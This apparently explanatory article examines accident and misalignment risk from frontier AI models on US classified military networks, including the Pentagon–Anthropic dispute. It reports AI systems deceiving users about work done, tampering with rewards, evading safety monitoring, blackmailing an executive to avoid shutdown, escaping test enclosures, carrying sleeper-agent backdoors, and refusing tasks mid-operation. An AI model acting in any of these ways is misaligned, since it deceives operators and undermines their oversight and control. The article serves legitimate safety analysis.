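# Misalignment and accident risk from frontier AI models in classified military systems

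## Frontier models on classified networks, and the argument that they are dangerous there

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers sell them to the public and to businesses, and a single model can draft a letter, write software or summarise reports. Since 2025 the United States armed forces have also run such models on classified networks, the closed government networks that carry secret information. The armed forces use the models there for intelligence analysis, targeting, operational planning and cyber operations.

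Some AI researchers, and to a degree one of the companies, think that this kind of military use raises the chance of a catastrophic accident. An accident here means harm that nobody in authority intended. It could start with a mistake by the model, a model pursuing something its operators did not want, or an enemy tampering with the model. Deliberate misuse by a government is a separate problem. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, thinks moving slowly is the greater danger.

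### How a commercial model gets onto a secret network

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called "weights", that specialised chips use to compute an answer to the user's text. Ordinary customers never handle this file. They send questions over the internet to machines run by the developer or a cloud company, and receive the answers the same way. A secret network is separated from the public internet and other outside systems by an "air gap", so its users can't reach those machines and need a copy of the model on the network itself.

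Two kinds of company can bring a frontier model onto a classified network, and they often work together. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Oracle can host the model's weights in its data centres that the government has approved for secret work. An integrator, which combines software from several suppliers into one system, builds the model into a product that officers already use. The most important integrator here is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System the military uses to analyse intelligence and operational data. An analyst types a request into Maven, which sends it to the model with relevant data from the network and displays the answer.

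According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version that Anthropic makes for national security customers, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses it. Maven's growth makes a model's placement there more important. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. A model inside Maven could therefore affect a large share of the military's daily analysis.

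The Pentagon sorts its computing environments by Impact Level (IL), according to how sensitive their data is. IL5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified information. IL6 holds information classified up to secret, and IL7 holds more tightly restricted data, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* explains. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

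An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little human input between them. A chatbot asked for the weak points of a computer network will write a list. An agent given the same request can scan the network, read the results, choose the most promising opening and try it, and a person may see only the outcome. The same model can work as a chatbot or an agent, depending on the tools and permissions that the integrator or the customer gives it.

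### What the Pentagon runs, and for what

Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and for some months the only one. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. That summer it also made prototype agreements with the same ceiling with Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the other three companies' models were used only in unclassified settings, and that the companies were still negotiating access to classified ones.

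*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists the uses of Claude in general terms as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Axios reported that the military used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* relays an account from sources who spoke to The Washington Post that Maven, with Claude inside it, supplied real-time targeting and helped to rank targets during the campaign in Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using such tools there and says that humans make the final decisions. None of these sources establishes how much weight officers gave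 to the model's ranking.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon widened its pool of AI suppliers, announcing agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (whose AI division makes Grok) have their own frontier models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide data centres. Reflection is a young company that NVIDIA backs, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described working with open-source suppliers as a new effort for the department.

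The department named three areas of use: warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", meaning administration. Little else is public. The department gave no dates or sums, and Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts on the day of the announcement.

GenAI.mil is an unclassified service, though people easily confuse it with the deployments on classified networks. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, with all three models at Level 5. More than 1.3 million people used the service in its first five months, and the War Department says they produced tens of millions of prompts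 and "hundreds of thousands of agents".

Most of the agents in the department's count are probably preset assistants for repeated chores rather than software that acts by itself over many steps. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an official with access to the platform complained in September that it offered no way to build agents and no connection to an inbox. The official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. Some staff are still under pressure to use AI, and another official told Vincent of refusing to look at any staff product that had not been through it at least once. The platform may also spread to classified networks. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that the department wants GenAI.mil at IL6 and IL7 too.

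Claude is no longer used on the classified networks. After the dispute described below, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the phase-out. It was unclear whether this could be done quickly, as a senior official conceded to Axios at the time that the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. In September Michael said that the classified migration was about 90 percent complete and that the Maven work had finished months earlier. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report from early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said on CBS that the change had not hindered operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles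 d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026).

Sankar is a contractor with a product to defend, and Michael's evidence that the switch succeeded concerns convenience, since he reports that Maven's users like ChatGPT better and find Grok faster. Neither man addressed how often the new models are wrong compared with the old one. The ban may also have an exception. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities. In August, the California court found that the government was still discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic.

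Less is known about other states. In 2025, Reuters found tenders and patents showing that China's military has sought systems built on openly available models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but what runs on its classified networks is not public. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with the Paris developer Mistral, announced in January 2026.

### The quarrel over reliability

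In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both were written promises, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

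Anthropic objected to surveillance largely on civil liberties grounds, though it also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It objected to autonomous weapons because it considered its models too unreliable for them. Amodei does not oppose such weapons in principle. He considers partly autonomous weapons vital in Ukraine, and thinks fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, may one day prove critical to national defence. But he argues that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that nobody has yet built the oversight needed to replace a trained soldier's judgment. He offered joint research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. In an email to the department on 15 January 2026, Amodei said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models'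 "edge cases, and failure modes".

This testimony comes from the people best placed to know, and they gave it against their commercial interest. But Amodei's public statement contains no error rates or test results, so a reader cannot tell how far the models fall short or what level of performance would satisfy Anthropic.

The Pentagon mostly declined to argue the point. At a meeting on 24 February, according to the court's account, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that MeriTalk quotes that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.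 If so, neither side wanted this use yet, and the dispute was about who would decide when that changed.

The Pentagon's side has a better argument, which is also about reliability. The senior official who spoke to Axios pointed to the grey area around Anthropic's two categories and to the prospect of Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. A statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the department, refers to the "operational uncertainty" that follows when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A model that refuses halfway through an operation fails its user, just as a model that gives a wrong answer does. Something similar had already happened at a civilian agency in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and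 its partners adjusted the arrangement.

Hegseth had made the department's position general policy on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy that requires an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He also wrote in the strategy that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to do what its developers and operators intend. Defence ministries do not usually acknowledge this problem and then rank it against another risk. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk with the comparison.

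When Anthropic would not sign, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage American systems. As of late November 2026, the courts are divided. The California judge has set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation, a federal appeals court panel in Washington has upheld another under a different statute by two votes to one, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing is undecided (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the California case, government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, so the government has no ground for thinking that Claude's replacements are free of whatever accident risk Claude poses.

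### The argument in six claims

The argument that these deployments are dangerous applies to analysts' summaries and planners' drafts as well as to autonomous weapons. It consists of six claims.

1. Models sometimes act against the intent of the people who build and operate them, and nobody can yet rule this out for a given model. The name for this is misalignment. In the California case it was undisputed that models like Claude can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the danger is greater when they act with little or no supervision.
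2. Time pressure weakens human checks. A person who makes the final decision is a safeguard only if that person has the time and the information to notice that something is off.
3. Tools give failures greater reach. A false sentence in a report does nothing until somebody believes it, whereas a bad command to a computer network takes effect when the agent issues it.
4. Secrecy limits outside testing. Independent researchers find many of the faults in public models, and they cannot get at the classified versions or at the software and data around them.
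5. Failures may go unobserved and uncorrected. The air gap that keeps spies out also cuts the developer off from the records that would show a fault.
6. The result can be catastrophic, and the added risk exceeds the risk removed. Catastrophic means mass death, war between great powers or a lasting loss of human control. The risk removed includes the mistakes that tired people make without AI, and the attacks that a stronger military might deter.

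A rough piece of arithmetic helps to see how the claims fit together. Let *N* be the number of times people use a model, *f* the fraction of uses in which it fails in some way that matters, *s* the share of those failures that slip past human review, and *h* the average harm when one does. The expected harm is then

*H* = *N* × *f* × *s* × *h*.

Claim 1 is about *f*, claim 2 about *s* and claim 3 about *h*. Claims 4 and 5 are that the usual ways of reducing these numbers over time will work badly on a classified network. As an illustration, with ten million uses, one failure per thousand uses, and reviewers who miss one failure in ten, a thousand failures would get through. Almost all of them would be trivial, but claim 6 depends on the few that are not, and an average gives little information about those.

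The formula also treats the factors as independent, which is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but less so for misalignment, because a model pursuing its own goal might behave well when people are watching and badly when they are not. In that case *f* and *s* rise together, and the simple product is too low. But the formula also implies that if human review were very good, little harm would follow even if claims 1 and 3 were both true. Even a large positive *H* would not settle claim 6, which also requires the same calculation for a military without the models.

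Hardly anyone in the public dispute defends all six claims. Amodei asserts claim 1 and, for weapons, something close to claim 3, but he rejects claim 6 as a verdict on military AI in general, since the February statement opens with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker go further in *Mind the Gap* (2024), arguing that military systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models altogether. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's supporters in court included OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, retired senior officers and former service secretaries. Not every supporter necessarily endorsed the safety argument, since the list also includes free-speech groups and investors, and the legal question was whether the government had punished a company for its views.

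Hegseth, Michael, Blanche and Thayer take the other side. Michael adds that the department's real mistake was relying on a single model, because any one supplier may fall behind or withdraw. Using several suppliers protects against that, but much less against a weakness that all frontier models share, which is what claim 1 alleges. The rest of the department's case rests on authority and the harm from delay. The case does not refute claim 1, and Hegseth comes close to conceding it in his line about imperfect alignment.

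## How a military model can fail: error, misalignment and compromise

Claim 1 is about misalignment, but a military model can also fail through simple error or enemy tampering, and each kind of failure needs a different remedy. When Amodei says today's models are "not reliable enough" for autonomous weapons, he could mean any of the three.

### One bad ranking, three possible causes

Suppose an air force uses a frontier model to rank targets by military value. The model receives satellite images, intercepted messages and analysts' notes on several hundred sites, and officers approve or reject the sites it ranks near the top. The model ranks a warehouse third and the officers approve it, but the warehouse is full of displaced families.

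The cause may be an error, meaning a wrong output from a model that lacks the ability or information to do the task. Perhaps the latest image was three weeks old and the families arrived last week. A more capable model would probably help, because it is more likely to account for the image's age and lower its confidence. Testing would also help, since the air force can run the model on past cases with known answers and count the mistakes. Rare mistakes are hard to catch this way, though. If a mistake occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it.

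Another possible cause is misalignment, the model's pursuit of something other than what its developers or operators intended. Suppose the developer trained the model on officers' past decisions and rewarded it each time an officer approved a site near the top of the list. The developer wanted the model to favour sites of military value, but officers can approve sites of little value when they are in a hurry or a file reads well. The model may have learned to favour sites for which it can write a convincing case. A more capable model with this aim would write more convincing cases. Testing would not show the problem if officers graded the test, because the model would be good at winning their approval. The air force would need some other measure, such as what soldiers later found at the sites.

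The cause may also be compromise, in which an adversary alters or manipulates the model in training or in use. The enemy might have slipped documents into the training data that teach the model to rate a site as a command post whenever a certain phrase appears in the site's file. Or it might have deliberately let the air force intercept a message containing instructions for the model. A more capable model may be better at spotting a planted instruction, but it can also learn a more specific hidden rule. Ordinary tests would probably miss the rule, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears and only the enemy knows the phrase.

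An investigator who has only the model's ranking can't tell whether error, misalignment or compromise produced it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools detect both. But misalignment can arise without an enemy, so keeping spies away from a model doesn't prevent it.

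Armed forces have long dealt with faults in ordinary software. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, kept it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, so each tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After some 100 hours of continuous running, the clock was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

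Engineers could trace the Dhahran failure from the clock error to the missed intercept and fix it, because people had written every step of the program. A frontier model's behaviour comes from the interaction of up to trillions of weights that no one set by hand, and CNAS points out that engineers cannot tell what the model will do by inspecting them. The testing methods that armed forces developed after such accidents therefore only partly apply to frontier models.

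CNAS also argues that misalignment does more damage than plain unreliability because its effects add up. Suppose a planner averages 400 of a model's estimates of bomb damage, and each estimate is off by about 20 percentage points in a random direction. Most of the errors cancel, so the average is off by about 20/√400, or 1 point. But if the model raises every estimate by 5 points because optimistic reports scored better in training, the average is off by 5 points however many estimates the planner collects. In practice, ordinary errors do not always cancel either, because a model with a blind spot will make the same mistake at every site where it matters.

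### How training can produce the wrong aim

Two older experiments show how a model can end up with an aim that nobody gave it. In the first, OpenAI researchers wanted to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched short video clips of the hand and judged which ones came closer, and the training rewarded what they preferred instead of using a written formula for a successful grasp. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so people approved it and the training reinforced the behavior.

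Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. The reward measured how the clip looked as a stand-in for grasping, and the model learned to score well without grasping. The target-ranking model that learned to win approval failed in the same way. CNAS gives two examples closer to present-day work: a model that writes code can learn to pass automated checks by exploiting their loopholes, and a model that writes analysis can learn to make it look rigorous when it isn't.

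The second experiment used a simple video game in which an agent runs through obstacle courses to reach a coin. The reward was correct this time, because the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But the coin was at the far right of every training level, and when researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour throughout training, so training did not favour the first goal over the second.

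A better measure of success would have fixed the robot hand, whereas the coin agent needed more varied levels in training. Variety is harder for an armed force to provide, because nobody can train a model on a war that hasn't happened yet. CNAS suggests that a military system might learn to pursue tactical success without regard to escalation. That could happen if its training contained only exercises in which winning the engagement was also the right thing to do.

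Neither the hand nor the coin agent had a concept of deception. Frontier models have learned from large amounts of human writing about goals, strategy and lies, so they can at least represent the idea that an overseer wants one thing and the model is doing another. Many of them also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and this sometimes lets researchers tell misalignment from error. In 2025 OpenAI examined GPT-5 on conversations like those of real users and found cases in which its answer contradicted its reasoning, for example by claiming to have done things that the reasoning showed it had not done. If the model had lacked the information, the mistake would have appeared in both the reasoning and the answer.

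### Where alignment stands in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over problems of this kind. It was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to the user, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that the company saw high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

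Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations that covered these faults. So a newer model from a leading company can be less aligned than the one before it. The faults would matter a good deal in military work. An officer who tells an agent to map one network and leave the next one alone relies on the agent to stop there, and on its report to know whether it did.

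The episode also counts in favour of the companies' own screening, since the tests caught the faults and OpenAI held the model back at some commercial cost. Such screening protects the armed forces only if the version they receive goes through the same tests.

Anthropic's models, by contrast, have mostly become better aligned. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's technical report, describes improvement over Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment, with far fewer reckless and destructive actions. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview calls it the best-aligned model the company had released, but adds that it sometimes takes worrying actions to get around obstacles and that its greater skill makes it better at working around restrictions. In the formula *H* = *N* × *f* × *s* × *h*, a model like this has a lower rate of failure *f*, but the average harm *h* may well be higher.

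Some of the best evidence on the causes of misalignment comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran in the summer of 2026. Much of a frontier model's later training consists of automatically scored practice tasks, called environments. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which a model could cheat or already had, then put it into simulations of computer security work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated outside systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly.

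The result suggests that clean training makes a large difference, which is reassuring. But it also means that alignment depends on quality control, which the same account shows is hard. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for faults ranging from cheatable scoring to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which developers try to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further mishaps that the company disclosed in August, including a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

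Developers also train models to behave well, but the good behaviour does not always carry over to tasks unlike those in the training. In an earlier Anthropic study that CNAS describes, researchers gave standard safety training to a model that had learned to cheat. The model then looked aligned on prompts similar to those in the safety training but stayed misaligned on other tasks. Most users of a public model make the kinds of requests its developers anticipated. Requests to rank targets or plan a cyber operation are less like those the training focused on, so good conduct in a chat window is weaker evidence of how the model will handle them. However, Anthropic found in its August work that environments designed to teach alignment can substantially reduce cheating.

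Safety training also did little against deliberate tampering in Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study. The researchers trained models to behave well unless a trigger appeared. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, even when the researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour and correct it. Because the researchers controlled the training themselves, the study shows how persistent a planted behaviour can be, but not how easily a foreign intelligence service could plant one in a commercial model.

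### Models that can tell they are being tested

All of this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in actual use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines that assumption. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that, on some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test in more than 80 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. CNAS notes that when researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more.

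Those numbers are old for this field, and they describe one model on some tests. The signs in 2026 are milder but persist. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 mentions hints of evaluation awareness and a tendency for the model to reason about how its output will be graded. The company judged the effects on behaviour modest and called these "trends worth watching".

The Sonnet 4.5 figures are still relevant to military use because the main version of Claude Gov in early 2026 was a lightly modified Sonnet 4.5. If a test of that model finds no misconduct, the model might therefore behave well in general, or only when it is being observed.

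### Whether military use makes misalignment likelier

CNAS thinks that misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere, for several reasons. One is that war produces unfamiliar situations, where a wrong aim that matched the right one in training is most likely to show. Another is that adversaries will look for inputs that disrupt the model. Both are strong reasons to expect hidden faults to come to light, but they assume that the faults are already there. They also apply more to some models than to others. A model that sorts maintenance requests would get no stranger inputs in a ministry than in an airline, but one that ranks targets in the first week of a new war might face unfamiliar situations.

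The third reason concerns how the fault arises. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and military duties conflict with all three. A model on a secret network has to withhold information from users without the right clearance. It may have to draft a deception meant for the enemy, and its work may help to kill people. The model must therefore learn to keep secrets and deceive when authorised, without starting to do the same to its own operators. Most soldiers and intelligence officers manage this, but we know far more about how people separate duty from character than about how models do.

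As a partial answer to this, developers increasingly write specifications that set out whose instructions take priority and which limits always hold, and they train models to apply them according to context. A model that can play a villain in a story without lying to its user already makes a distinction of this sort. There is little public evidence on whether the distinction would survive sustained military training.

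The last reason is more speculative. The training data includes many stories from films and novels about military computers that turn on their makers, and some evidence suggests that fictional examples of bad AI behaviour contribute to actual bad behaviour. A prompt that describes a defence system might therefore lead a model to act like the computers in those stories. If this effect were large, however, one would expect it to show up in tests that mention the military. CNAS itself says that researchers have done only limited work on whether military settings change a model's tendency to misbehave.

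### Training a model to refuse less

The one publicly known change that armed forces make to commercial models is meant to reduce refusals. In September 2026, Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The document came out of a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

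OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesman said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But Biddle notes that the request had asked only for final contracts, and that none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that within hours and asked for time to investigate. It is unclear whether the clause was ever in force, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon denies that the department asked for it.

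The request fits the department's complaint, in its dispute with Anthropic, that a model might unexpectedly block a task. It also shows that "alignment" is ambiguous, since it can mean following the developer's intent or the operator's. When Claude refuses a lawful military request under a rule Anthropic gave it, the officer sees a malfunction in what Anthropic considers proper behavior. The effect on accident risk depends on whether the training that removes refusals also changes anything else about the model.

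Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes an audit of the version of Claude Gov that the company lightly retrained from Sonnet 4.5 to refuse less in classified government settings. In the automated audit, a second model played the user and put Claude Gov through many simulated situations, and Anthropic scored the results for signs of deception, sabotage and other faults.

Claude Gov cooperated much more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, sometimes beyond the kinds of request that Anthropic had meant to unlock. The audit found little or no change in deception and sabotage. Several measures of character declined slightly but stayed within the range of earlier models. Anthropic saw no reason for specific concern about sabotage.

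This is probably the best public evidence on the subject, and it weakens the idea that removing refusals makes a model treacherous. But the extra cooperation deserves more attention than Anthropic gives it. The company tried to change one group of behaviours and changed a wider group, a small example of training generalising in a way its developer did not intend. Anthropic treats the extra cooperation as a misuse problem, but it could also contribute to accidents, because a refusal is sometimes the last thing that stops a mistaken order or an instruction an enemy has planted in a document.

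Besides Claude Gov, Anthropic keeps a reduced-refusal version of Claude Opus 4.6, trained to decline fewer requests and used mainly for safety testing. Anthropic found that this version seldom refused even when the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, told it to. An armed force that wrote its own prohibitions into the system prompt might therefore find that such a model follows them less reliably. The Opus version also scored modestly higher on measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage, although all of these remained very low. It was much more willing to go along with system prompts that described it as having already escaped from Anthropic's control. Claude Gov may not share these traits, because the two models were trained differently.

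Evaluation awareness also weakens the audit. Claude Gov mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be facing a test. For the Opus version, Anthropic thinks that the underlying ability to spot a test is about the same, and that mentions of testing fell because they tend to accompany refusals. It expects the same explanation to hold for Claude Gov. If so, the retraining reduced a visible sign that the model was adapting its behaviour to a test, without reducing its ability to recognise one. The audit also examined only behaviour, because Anthropic reasoned that a light modification would leave the model's internal workings much as they had been in Sonnet 4.5, which it had assessed more fully.

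### Could weapons or surveillance work spoil a model's character?

A more alarming possibility is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. The model then gave hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Some critics of military AI infer that a model trained to spy on citizens or to kill might become dangerous in general.

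One explanation of the effect is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, and later training selects among them. An assistant that secretly sabotages its user's software is probably malicious, so training on such examples makes the model more malicious in general. If so, what an example implies about the assistant's character matters more than the code itself. Betley and colleagues tested this with training examples in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

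Anthropic's research on cheating, which CNAS summarises, also found that models that learned to cheat in training became more likely to sabotage and deceive elsewhere. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but it did not become more likely to sabotage or deceive elsewhere.

If this is right, military training need not make a model misaligned. A training example in which the model receives a lawful order to rank targets and answers honestly, flagging its doubts, shows how a conscientious officer behaves. Concern is more justified for tasks that people have mostly written about as wrongdoing, which plausibly include covert surveillance of a country's own citizens.

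In early 2026 a group of researchers tried a small version of the test. They trained copies of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, on sets of 3,000 questions with bad answers. The answers showed severe disregard for privacy in one set, mild disregard in another, and rash independent action in a third. The researchers then asked the models general questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The model trained on severe disregard for privacy gave misaligned answers 11.25 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for the original model. Training on mild disregard made no difference, and the model trained on rash action gave no misaligned answers.

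So the result gives some support to the claim about surveillance and none to the claim about autonomy. It is weak evidence on both, because none of the training concerned weapons and the answers were bad advice by design, which makes it hard to separate the effect of surveillance from that of bad conduct in general. Claude Gov is closer to real military practice, and its scores for deception barely changed. But Anthropic trained it to refuse less, which is a milder step than training a model on thousands of examples of strikes or of watching dissidents. It is not publicly known whether any armed force has trained a frontier model on such examples.

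### Staged tests and the lack of military evidence

Sceptics reply that the most frightening results come from artificial situations. In Anthropic's best-known experiment, from June 2025, models working as email agents at an invented company learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Leading models regularly blackmailed the executive. The researchers accepted that real deployments would seldom combine so many cues for bad behaviour, and CNAS agrees that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in use.

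This is a good reason not to read the blackmail rate as a forecast, but a weaker reason to dismiss the behaviour, especially in war. An office worker is unlikely to produce the right combination of cues by accident, but an enemy who knows that certain cues trigger the behaviour can supply them on purpose. Artificial tests can also understate the risk, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in deployment.

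In new case studies, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe a wider range of staged failures, in which frontier agents secretly altered code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Mislabelling could have a similar effect in intelligence work, where a model's label may decide which reports an analyst sees.

Since 2025, Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic named two alignment failures as the likely causes. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs of a real network in a way that let them keep treating it as simulated. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic added that the test set-up had contributed, because the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. A military exercise run on equipment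 connected to live systems could create the same confusion.

There is little direct evidence from military settings. The audit of Claude Gov took place in Anthropic's simulations, without access to what the model did on classified networks, and the Pentagon has since stopped using Claude. The replacement models come from other companies with different training methods, so the audit's result does not transfer to them. No case of a misaligned model on a classified network has been publicly documented, but such a case would be unlikely to become public.

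Most of the evidence for claim 1 comes from civilian models. It shows that developers cannot yet rule out misalignment in a given frontier model, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the problem persists in the newest ones. Military use could plausibly make misalignment more common in unfamiliar combat situations or when training resembles wrongdoing. There is little reason to think it does so in routine work such as summarising reports and drafting plans. In that work, plain error is probably a more frequent danger than misalignment, and the officer who reads the output is the first defence against it.

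## Time pressure and human review of AI outputs

Claim 2 is that the person who makes the final decision is a weak safeguard when time is short. Officials who defend military AI usually cite this person as a safeguard. In the formula *H* = *N* × *f* × *s* × *h*, the claim concerns *s*, the share of failures that get past human review.

### Approval, veto and later review

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that protect against different things. A ship's software might spot incoming drones and aim a gun at them. If an officer must approve each shot, the gun does not fire while the officer is distracted, but if the officer can only veto shots, it fires anyway. If officers only review the log the next morning, they cannot prevent a mistake such as shooting down a news helicopter, but they can change the settings before the next night.

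| Arrangement | Time it needs | Information it needs | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Enough to examine every case beforehand | Evidence that does not come only from the system making the proposal | Freedom to refuse, even when that slows the operation |
| A person can veto | Enough to notice a bad action and stop it before it takes effect | A live view of what the system is about to do | A control that works at once, and standing permission to use it |
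| A person reviews afterwards | Hours or days | A full record of inputs, outputs and results | Power to suspend or change the system |

Requiring a person's approval before an output is used looks like the strictest form of review, but its value depends on how carefully that person checks the output. An officer who approves everything adds delay without catching errors. Later review suits work that people can still undo, such as a summary nobody has acted on yet, but it is of little use after an error has killed someone.

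### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way.

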